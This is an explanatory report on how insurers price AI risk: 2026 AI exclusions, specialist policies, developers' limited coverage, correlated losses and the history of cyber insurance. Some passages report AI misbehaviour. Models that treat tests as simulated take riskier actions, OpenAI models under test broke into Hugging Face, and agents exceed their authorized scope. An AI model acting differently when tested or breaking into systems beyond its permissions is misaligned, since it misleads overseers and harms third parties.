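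Tests can also overstate an agent's risk. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may take risks that it would avoid in real use. Anthropic at first believed this had happened in its cybersecurity incidents. An insurer that priced from such a test would charge too much.

Underpricing is the more serious problem for anyone using premiums to check a safety profile. If a developer and an insurer run similar tests on the same model, both can get the same falsely reassuring result, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Evidence from real work reduces this risk. Models took the conversations replayed by Williams and colleagues for tests about as rarely as they did live ones, and an insurer could replay a customer's past work with a new model in the same way before the customer switched to it. Logs of the new model's own work are better still, but they don't exist until the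 agent is in use. The first premium for a new model therefore has to rely mostly on tests. The policy may come up for renewal before the insurer has much other evidence, and the customer may have changed models again by then.

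## The AI exclusions of 2026 and the specialist policies sold in their place

Insurers price most of the policies that pay for AI losses today without using tests or logs. Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented, and the client sues. The firm's malpractice insurer would probably have to pay, because its policy covers professional mistakes and doesn't mention AI. But the insurer probably based the premium on the firm's size, field and past claims, so a firm that checks every citation would pay the same as a similar firm that checks none. Snape (2026) reported in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that AI claims against lawyers have begun to appear.

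Insurers use the term silent cover when a policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them. According to an AIUC report cited by CSIS, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. CSIS also quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A premium for silent cover therefore contains almost no information about AI, however much the insurer may end up paying.

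Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, they faced cyber losses under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state clearly whether each policy covered such losses, and the changes took several years, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* The market for separate cyber policies grew as insurers excluded cyber losses from other policies.

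AI is harder to separate from other risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may be the cause of a loss, a tool someone used, the product that failed or just part of the background. A faked video of an executive that tricks an employee into sending money could fall under a crime policy or a cyber policy. Old wording also leaves open whether harm from AI is an "occurrence", roughly an accident, which is what general liability policies cover. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* expects that courts will have to decide.

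### What the new wordings remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader exclusion. The descriptions below of the three ISO forms follow Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors*.

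| Wording | Type of policy | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | All claims arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only those for "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Claims arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over any use of any AI |

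The ISO forms apply only to generative AI, so a model that scores loan applicants would probably fall outside them. But the phrase "arising out of" can cover harm only indirectly connected to the AI. If a furniture maker used a chatbot to write assembly instructions and a badly assembled shelf fell on a customer, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

Berkley's exclusion removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS notes that an insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. If shareholders sued a company's directors over a disastrous acquisition and mentioned that the forecasts came from an AI, the directors could lose their cover. Plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so their lawyers may leave AI out of the complaint, which would make AI losses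 even harder to count.

Leung and colleagues compared a list of 55 AI threats, from invented answers to hijacked agents, with insurers' public materials. They judged that Berkley's form clearly excludes 39 of the threats and the ISO forms only three. They counted strictly, however, and expect the ISO forms to exclude more in practice.

ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Existing cyber and technology policies may already exclude agents by accident. CSIS warns that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does. Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit.

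### Filed exclusions and exclusions in use

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the groups that have filed. In April the technology news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

These figures count exclusions that regulators have given insurers permission to use. Each insurer then decides which policies to attach its exclusion to, usually at renewal, and may never attach it to any. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Surplus lines insurers, however, generally don't need approval for their wording, so any exclusions they already use don't appear in the filings.

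Competition also discourages insurers from using the AI exclusions they have filed. Insurance Insider reports that softening liability prices make insurers reluctant to exclude AI, since a customer who dislikes the exclusion can find another insurer. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November. Nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion.

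### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

The usual defence of exclusions is that insurers cannot yet cover AI on normal terms. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Problem with generative AI |
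|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge when nobody has tested the system properly |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can survive | One failure could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Moderate typical losses | Fines and large-scale misinformation could be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
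| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the customer | Hard to check how a business manages its AI |
| Adequate premiums | Prices that cover losses but stay affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits that customers find acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
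| Legality | Clear and lawful cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the results, identifies three criteria as the most serious problems: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (In one passage, CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss.) The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate. It also considers older AI that does one narrow task fairly insurable, which is consistent with Munich Re's experience with performance guarantees.

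A model could become much safer and still do badly on two of the three, because the maximum loss depends partly on how many businesses share the model, and information asymmetry depends on what the insurer can see. The fact that generative AI is hard to insure therefore doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous.

### What buyers and underwriters believe

The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The association found the second result surprisingly high and advised interpreting it with caution.

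More than 60 percent of the companies with over 50 employees believed that their existing policies covered these risks. Many may have been right, but only because of silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. The survey also found early signs of adverse selection, as demand was strongest among companies that used generative AI most often or had already suffered severe failures. An insurer can measure heavy use and charge accordingly. Past failures are a bigger problem because an applicant can play them down and the insurer has few ways to check.

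Underwriters were less worried about AI than the exclusions suggest. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, received 144 survey responses in mid-2025, nearly all from underwriters. It published results for four scenarios and scored each out of 25 by multiplying its ratings for plausibility and size of loss.

| Scenario | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice | 10.72 |
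| An AI malfunction takes systems down and interrupts business | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 8.19 |
| A product designed or made by AI needs a recall | 4.57 |

Insurers called their customers' safeguards inadequate in only 18 percent of all responses, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The Lloyd's Market Association explains that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI", collect little data on it and have few claims to learn from, so their answers were mostly opinions. None of the four scenarios drew more than 19 responses. In the professional advice scenario, 89 percent called the safeguards adequate, yet a third said they didn't know whether customers were testing their AI properly.

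The survey covers London and came before most of the American filings, so it doesn't strictly conflict with them. An underwriter can also expect modest losses from each customer and still fear accumulation risk.

### Abraham and Sharkey's case against pessimism

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that several kinds of "silent" policy, which don't mention AI, already cover AI liability. They predict that affirmative cover, which names AI losses, will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance began with small, narrow policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the US. They also want courts and insurers to consider each category of harm separately, so that a rule about bodily injury from AI, for example, need not apply to other forms of liability.

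Leung and colleagues found eight products that publicly offer cover for invented answers. Among the pairs of threat and product on which an insurer had taken any visible position, 53 percent were offers of cover, 28 percent were silent and 20 percent were exclusions. They describe an exclusion as "a market response, not an insurability finding", because one insurer often covers what another excludes. The 53 percent is an upper bound because they counted a risk as covered if the marketing material named it, and the contract may cover less.

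CSIS makes the opposite case, arguing that insurers can't check how customers use AI, that the limits on specialist policies are tiny compared with lawsuits worth billions, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It also finds that 90 of the 112 combinations of AI risk and type of insurance in a matrix from the Geneva Association's report are excluded. That figure overstates the gap in coverage because it includes combinations that no buyer would expect to find covered, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. It also can't measure insurers' retreat from AI coverage, which began after the 2023 analysis by the broker Aon that the matrix adapts.

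Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about the everyday losses of companies that use AI, where several insurers already compete. Their case is weaker for very large losses, and the new exclusions are reducing the silent cover that their argument relies on. They also address only whether cover will be available, and a thriving market could still base its prices on revenue and headcount.

### Armilla, Testudo, CFC and Cowbell

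Four specialist insurance products each define an AI loss differently. One of them is the liability policy that Armilla, a managing general agent backed by the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer and by Axis Capital, launched in April 2025. The policy pays legal costs and damages when an AI model underperforms, for example by inventing answers or making other errors, and can also cover regulatory violations. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Leung and colleagues say the policy fills a gap for companies with in-house AI, which ordinary technology policies often exclude or underinsure. An underwriter can't recognize underperformance without knowing how well the model worked at the start, so this kind of policy gives the underwriter a reason to examine the model itself.

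Testudo began selling policies in January 2026 to medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. A lawsuit brought during the policy year triggers coverage. Testudo also compiles the count of AI lawsuits that CSIS cites, and it probably assesses customers more by who gets sued, and for what, than by tests of their models. Its prices could therefore reflect legal exposure accurately without measuring how safe the models are.

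In June 2026 CFC, a London specialist, instead wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its existing product lines. The buyers are customers who already need one of those policies, and the trigger and limit largely depend on the policy. This gives customers certainty with little effort. But because the AI cover isn't sold separately, outsiders can't examine its price. Any charge for it is included in the premium for the whole policy.

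In November 2026, Cowbell announced a standalone AI liability policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that let AI agents handle customer service, payments and other core work. It goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). An "AI Incident" triggers coverage. The term includes manipulation by an attacker, discrimination, and an agent exceeding its authorized scope, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output.

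Cowbell's policy can pay for some of these incidents even if nobody sues. It may cover the cost of investigating an incident and correcting bad output, money lost to unapproved payments, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. If Cowbell recorded every incident its customers reported, it would collect evidence about agents that exceed their permissions, which is close to what safety researchers want to know. The announcement doesn't state a coverage limit or the questions applicants must answer, so it is unclear how much the price will depend on the agent.

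CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. It also says insurers favour customers whose AI they can inspect. AXA XL, for example, covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Most businesses are in the second group. None of the four specialists appears to have published its premiums, so outsiders can't yet tell whether safer customers pay less.

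### A loss history made of deepfakes and copyright suits

These insurers need past losses to check their prices against, and the record is thin. Businesses rank AI second among the risks that worry them in an annual Allianz survey, but it isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Allianz thinks the confirmed losses are "just the tip of the iceberg", because insurers file AI losses under cyber, directors' or product liability and most have no system for tracking them. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

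Lawsuits are easier to count. CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent from the year before. If AI use grew as fast as AIUC estimates, lawsuits per unit of use fell by almost half.

Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. With costs this far apart, an average depends mostly on whether it includes the largest case.

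In October 2026, a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits gave insurers a first, rough loss history for AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deepfakes and copyright disputes lead that history, and that the ordinary companies brokers insure against their own use of AI barely appear in it.

This history helps an insurer of media companies or AI developers, but it can't be used to price coverage for a bank's AI support agent. For that, an insurer needs data on claims against similar companies, what those claims cost, and how many similar companies had no claims. Even ten such lawsuits in a year would be consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year.

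The study is even less useful for checking a safety profile. In a deepfake fraud, a criminal deceives an employee with a generated image or voice, and the victim's own AI may have worked perfectly. Copyright suits often concern the books and pictures that a developer used for training. Neither kind of loss is much evidence of whether an agent obeys its instructions or a chatbot handles a suicidal user safely. Deployers could be absent from the record because their AI rarely causes serious harm, but it could also be because their losses are classified under other labels, as Allianz suspects, or have not yet reached a court.

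### Why exclusions can't rank companies by safety

An insurer may exclude AI even when many of its customers use it safely. Suppose half of its customers will each cause $2,000 a year in AI losses and the other half $18,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. The average is $10,000, so it charges everyone $12,500 for AI cover. The careful companies decline, and the insurer loses $5,500 on each careless one that stays. It can then raise the price above $18,000 or exclude AI from every policy. If it excludes AI, a company that has a person approve every payment gets the same exclusion as one that lets an agent spend freely.

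An AI exclusion shows that the insurer found no price at which it was willing to offer cover, but not whether it expected large losses, feared one failure shared by many customers, or had no data. The exclusion usually applies whichever model the customer runs, so this market neither rewards a developer for a safer model nor penalizes it for exaggerating a model's safety.

A few exclusions refer to evidence about models. According to Leung and colleagues, some insurers of architects and engineers cite Stanford research that found high rates of invented answers, between 58 and 88 percent in the worst group of tests. But that research tested how older models answered legal questions, which is a poor guide to how often a current model gets a building's drawings wrong. The exclusions also apply to all models alike.

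Prices would become informative about AI risk if insurers offered the excluded cover for an extra premium. If a company could buy a policy for $40,000 with the exclusion or $43,000 without it, the insurer would be charging $3,000 for that company's AI risk. If a second company had to pay $9,000 more for the same cover and the same amount of AI use, the insurer would seem to consider it about three times as risky. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, write that some insurers are considering cover and prices that depend on how well each company governs its AI. Those insurers would then have to find out which safeguards a company really uses, and they have no reason to do that for a risk they exclude.

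Exclusions may still make companies more careful. A business that pays for its own AI losses has more reason to prevent them than one with silent cover, provided it has enough money to lose and knows about the exclusion. The Geneva Association's survey suggests that many businesses might not know about it. A company that wrongly believes it has cover may take no extra care, and nobody may be able to pay the people it harms.

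## What insurance OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is enough for a shop that uses an AI support agent, but frontier developers face single claims in the billions. A premium charged to a frontier developer would be the most direct outside check on its safety profile, because the insurer would be covering the company that wrote the profile. OpenAI and Anthropic buy insurance, but the little public information about it concerns the amount of cover, not the premiums.

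### A disputed limit and a $1.5 billion settlement

According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that a second person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but that all the sources agreed it fell far short of the potential losses. Even $300 million is less than a sixth of what Oregon alone is now demanding.

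Anthropic's best-known loss is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in 2025 to settle a copyright case. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, but Semafor, citing the Financial Times, wrote that only some of it would come from the company's own funds. Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that insurance had not fully paid for the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it.

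Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. In it, the company told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. The company also disclosed that directors' insurance was getting more expensive.

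Anthropic's share offering filing warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Two months earlier, the company had rated its misalignment risk in high-stakes situations as "low". Both statements can be true, since the rating is about likelihood and the warning is about how bad the worst case could be. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger in a share offering, because shareholders can sue over omissions. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot" and treating alignment problems as ordinary business ones. An insurer asked to cover the catastrophe would have to estimate its probability, which neither the rating nor the warning provides.

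Investors can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. It filed confidentially for its own share offering in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and no public version of the filing appears to exist as of early December 2026.

### Insuring themselves through a captive

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The parent company funds the captive, pays it premiums and collects from it after a loss. This can bring tax advantages, and it sets money aside before a loss occurs. CSIS notes that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber and platform risks. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements.

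A captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, doesn't provide an independent assessment of that company's risk. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then lost a $1 billion lawsuit, OpenAI's owners would be $1 billion poorer, just as they would have been without the captive. A captive that underestimated the risk would not lose anyone else's money, so it has much less reason than an independent insurer to doubt its parent's safety claims. If the captive passed some of its risk to reinsurers, they would have their own money at stake and would want to examine the models, but their price would almost certainly stay private.

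### Why insurers stop at a few hundred million dollars

CSIS puts the visible ceiling on cover for frontier developers in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for its buildings or cargo. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for model providers. Capacity is the amount of risk that insurers can bear, and it is limited by their capital. LawAI explains that highly volatile losses use up more capacity because insurers need to hold more capital in case of a bad year.

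Some of the volatility comes from the lawsuits, since nobody knows what a jury will award for a death linked to a chatbot. Kalinich worries more about a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Insurance normally becomes more predictable as an insurer adds customers. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent of one another, the standard deviation is:

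√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims, or $10 million

The insurer can be fairly confident that it will pay between $80 million and $120 million, and even the worst year in 200 should cost only about $126 million.

Now suppose that every customer uses the same model. Half of each customer's 1 percent risk still comes from its own mistakes, and the other half is the chance of a fault in the model that causes a claim under every policy at once. The insurer still expects to pay about $100 million a year, but it pays about $50 million in a typical year and $10 billion roughly once in 200 years. Selling another 10,000 policies to users of the same model would raise the $10 billion loss to $20 billion.

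The insurer has to hold capital to survive such a year, and its investors want a return on that capital. The last column below adds a 6 percent return on the capital to the expected loss of $10,000 per policy.

| Customers' models | Typical year | Year the insurer must survive | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | $100 million | $126 million | $10,200 |
| Three models, a third of customers on each | $50 million | $3.4 billion | $30,000 |
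| One model | $50 million | $10 billion | $69,000 |

Each customer has the same chance of a claim in all three rows, but the premium in the third row is almost seven times the premium in the first. An outsider who ignored the cost of capital would conclude that the third group's AI was far more dangerous.

The middle row is close to the best an insurer can do at present, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports a combined share of more than 80 percent for the three largest developers. Spreading customers across three models reduces the loss in the worst year, but it also makes a failure of at least one model about three times as likely. The example is deliberately extreme, since customers give the same model different tools and safeguards, and a real fault would probably miss many of them. But a fault that affected only one customer in 20 would still cost an insurer whose customers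 all used one model $500 million, or five years of expected losses.

A fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of the businesses that deploy it, and reinsurers can't easily spread that risk because the other insurers they cover have customers using the same models. The same fault would also lead to lawsuits against the model's developer, so an insurer that covers many deployers would increase its exposure to that fault by covering the developer too. It might therefore refuse to insure the developer at any price the developer could afford, even if it hasn't assessed the developer's safety.

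### Why the developers have little reason to buy more

The buyers aren't pushing hard for more cover either. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, and the copyright settlement was equal to a little over 1 percent of that. A company with that much money can cover ordinary losses itself and avoid an insurer's markup over expected claims. It doesn't need insurance to stay solvent, though it may still want some because insurers are good at handling claims and some customers demand proof of cover.

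No company could pay for the largest losses, and a developer is judgment-proof for any damages beyond its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how this weakens the incentive to be careful. It compares real companies with an ideal one that pays for all the harm it causes, and so keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. Trout works for AIUC, which didn't fund this research.

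In a hypothetical case, a developer whose assets would sell for $200 billion has a 0.2 percent chance per year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Spending $500 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1 percent and reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only $200 billion, which means its own expected loss would fall by only $200 million a year, and on these numbers alone it would not take the precaution.

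The developer would also decline to insure the other $800 billion. A fair premium for that layer would be $1.6 billion a year, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. If the loss occurred without the policy, the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would go unpaid. The developer would still lose its own $200 billion if it had the policy, but the victims would receive the rest. The premium would therefore benefit only other people, which is the main reason some proposals would make such cover compulsory.

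The example leaves out the owners' incentive to protect the value of their company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News, and a disaster could destroy most of that value before any court awarded damages. But the lost value can't compensate anyone, and the prospect of losing it deters a company only if the people running it believe that the disaster could happen to them. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups backed by venture capital.

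Competition weakens the incentive further. Trout describes a race for market share that the companies see as a matter of survival and that diverts research spending from safety. Safety research also costs a lot up front, and rivals can often use the results without paying, so each company does less of it than the industry as a whole needs. An accident at one developer could also damage the reputation of them all, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of nuclear power, so a careful company gets only part of the benefit of its care.

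Anthropic's filing supports some of this account. According to EconoTimes, the company told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI, and would slow down only if the whole industry did.

In principle an insurer could instead discourage recklessness by charging reckless developers higher annual premiums, so that they pay now for a distant danger. At today's coverage limits, it has very little leverage. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, or more than $180 million a day. A $300 million policy limit is less than two days' revenue, and the premium would be smaller still. No plausible discount would persuade a company to delay a new model by a month for extra tests.

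Trout thinks insurance could do the most good by covering catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. When a product hurts customers, they stop buying it, so the seller already loses sales, but other victims have no purchases to stop. He concludes that insurers won't cover these accidents on the necessary scale unless governments intervene, which is reasonable given how weak both supply and demand are.

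### How contracts pass the loss to deployers

Developers also use contracts to keep many losses from reaching their own insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. CSIS finds that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, and cites Gallagher Re's observation that such contracts typically give no warranty of performance. Even large companies report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they have few developers to choose from.

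Suppose a logistics company pays a developer $600,000 a year, and an agent built on the developer's model deletes shipping records belonging to the company's clients. The clients win $20 million in damages from the logistics company. The company can recover at most $600,000 from the developer, or 3 percent of the loss, even if the model caused all of it. The remaining $19.4 million falls on the logistics company and, if it has a policy that doesn't exclude AI, its insurer. If the logistics company goes bankrupt, the clients bear whatever is left unpaid.

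The cap binds only the customer who agreed to it. People who never signed the contract can still sue the developer directly, as the families in the ChatGPT cases have done, and ask for full damages. The cap mostly affects financial losses, the kind businesses suffer when agents make mistakes.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all make an exception for intellectual property, promising to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. According to CSIS, these promises exclude harms including bodily injury, employment discrimination, defamation, cyberattacks and harm from an agent acting on its own. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to pay someone else's losses), which could leave the developer with a very large bill.

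Developers can fairly defend the caps by saying that they don't fully control how a model is used, but the caps apply just as much when the fault is in the model. A company with millions of users can't know what each of them will do, and the deployer chooses the model's tools, permissions and supervision. A deployer that lets an agent delete records without a backup is partly at fault.

This makes the developer's premium a poor measure of safety, because the developer keeps the copyright risk, which has little to do with safety, and passes much of the malfunction risk to deployers. Suppose its insurer expected $40 million a year in copyright losses and $40 million in malfunction losses. If the caps removed nine tenths of the malfunction losses, the total expected loss would fall from $80 million to $44 million, and copyright would account for about 91 percent of it. Halving the rate of malfunctions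 would then lower the expected loss by less than 5 percent, so the premium would barely change even if the model became much safer. The malfunctions would instead add to the losses of deployers, most of whose insurers set prices by revenue and headcount.

### Who would pay for the Hugging Face breach

A developer cannot pass a risk to a deployer when there isn't one. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had not sold the models for this purpose, and no customer had given them instructions.

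The first costs of a break-in fall on the victim, which has to find out what the intruder reached, replace passwords and access keys, repair its systems and warn its users. If the intruder reached users' data, those users may also have claims against the platform. Hugging Face could then try to recover its costs from OpenAI, but the law offers limited help. Product liability covers products that a company sells, and these models were being tested. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. Federal hacking law allows victims to sue, but it is aimed at people who break in on purpose, and possibly nobody at OpenAI intended this breach. However, a contractual cap on liability would not protect OpenAI unless Hugging Face had suffered the loss as its customer.

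Several policies might respond, though each has a likely obstacle.

| Policy | Who holds it | What it usually covers | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hugging Face | Investigation, repairs, lost income, users' claims | Wording that assumes a human attacker |
| General liability | OpenAI | Injury and damage to physical property | Data usually don't count as physical property |
| Technology professional liability | OpenAI | Mistakes in services for customers | OpenAI was running a test, not serving a customer |
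| Cover for emerging AI risks | OpenAI | Whatever the private wording includes | A large deductible |

Hugging Face's own cyber insurer would most likely pay for the breach, and could then sue OpenAI to recover the money. Even if the suit succeeded, OpenAI's insurers might pay nothing. For example, if the breach cost $5 million and OpenAI's deductible were $10 million (both figures are invented), OpenAI would pay the whole sum itself. The breach would then not appear in OpenAI's claims record, even though it alarmed safety researchers.

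The breach prompted the search in which Anthropic found four incidents of its own, but its effect on insurance is less clear. A careful underwriter would treat the breach and those incidents as evidence of how well the two companies contain their models. The underwriter might charge more or require better isolation before renewing a policy, but outsiders would not see either change.

### The developers' missing price

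OpenAI's and Anthropic's premiums and policy wording do not appear to be public, and neither does any account of what their underwriters examined. The low coverage limits can't replace premiums as a measure of safety, because they would be low however safe the models were, given that many customers use the same models and the companies buying the insurance are rich.

Deployers' premiums can fill only part of the gap. An outsider who saw enough of them might learn how often a model fails in customer service or accounting. But they can't reflect the risks of what a developer does with a model before release or inside its own offices, because no deployer is involved. Examples include tests like the one that reached Hugging Face and Anthropic's internal work with its unreleased "Model 2". Only the developer's own insurer would have a reason to price those risks, and its policy may have a limit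 of $300 million or less. In a $100 billion disaster, that insurer would pay at most 0.3 percent of the loss, however badly it had misjudged the developer's safety.

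## Did cyber insurance premiums track security?

Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, ransomware and other failures of computer security. American officials once hoped it would reward careful companies with lower premiums, and some people now hope AI insurance will do the same. The cyber insurance market is almost 30 years old, and many insurers have had to publish their pricing formulas, so researchers have been able to check whether insurers charged careful companies less.

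### From breach notices to a hope about premiums

The insurer AIG sold an early policy for internet risks in 1997, according to getAbstract's summary of a book on cyber insurance. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, with a 25 percent discount for companies that held a certificate from the National Computer Security Association. Nobody had claims data, so AIG used the certificate instead, as insurers now do for AI agents.

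Demand for cyber insurance grew once companies had to disclose breaches. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had taken their personal data. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that these notices led to class actions, and that insurers began selling cover for the legal bills. It cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers later extended the cover to ransomware and other attacks.

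In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. They could also update their requirements every year, while a regulation might take several years to pass. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) quotes the department's expectation that insurers would encourage good practice by "basing premiums on an insureds level of self-protection".

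### What insurers asked and what they charged for

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 documents that insurers filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017, and found 69 distinct pricing formulas.

| Type of formula | Number | What the price depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 15 | Nothing about the customer |
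| Flat rate with hazard groups | 4 | A rough risk category |
| Base rate | 11 | Size, industry, limit, deductible and similar factors |
| Base rate with security questions | 39 | The same factors, plus answers about security |

One insurer assumed that a small business had a 0.2 percent chance per year of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged every customer $153, which left 35 percent of the premium for expenses and profit.

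Many of the numbers in these formulas had little to do with cyberattacks. One insurer told regulators that it had no claims from the previous three years to work with. Another borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary insurance, which covers mistakes in managing employee benefit plans. Several set their rates by looking at competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues paraphrase in a presentation as "We're using someone else's guess." If five insurers charged similar premiums, four of them could have copied the fifth instead of estimating the risk independently.

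Insurers did ask about security. The study found 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Insurers asked a good deal about how much sensitive data the applicant held, but little about how its systems were built. They usually asked whether the applicant had a security policy, but not what it contained. Only one questionnaire covered how much the company spent on security.

### One premium, step by step

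In *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting*, Khalili, Liu and Romanosky calculate an example premium using an insurer's actual rate tables. The customer is a technology company with $6 million in annual revenue that wants a $2.5 million limit and a $100,000 deductible.

| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for revenue of $5–10 million | – | $7,500 |
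| Technology company | × 1.2 | $9,000 |
| Deductible of $100,000 instead of $25,000 | × 0.87 | $7,830 |
| Limit of $2.5 million instead of $1 million | × 1.865 | $14,602.95 |
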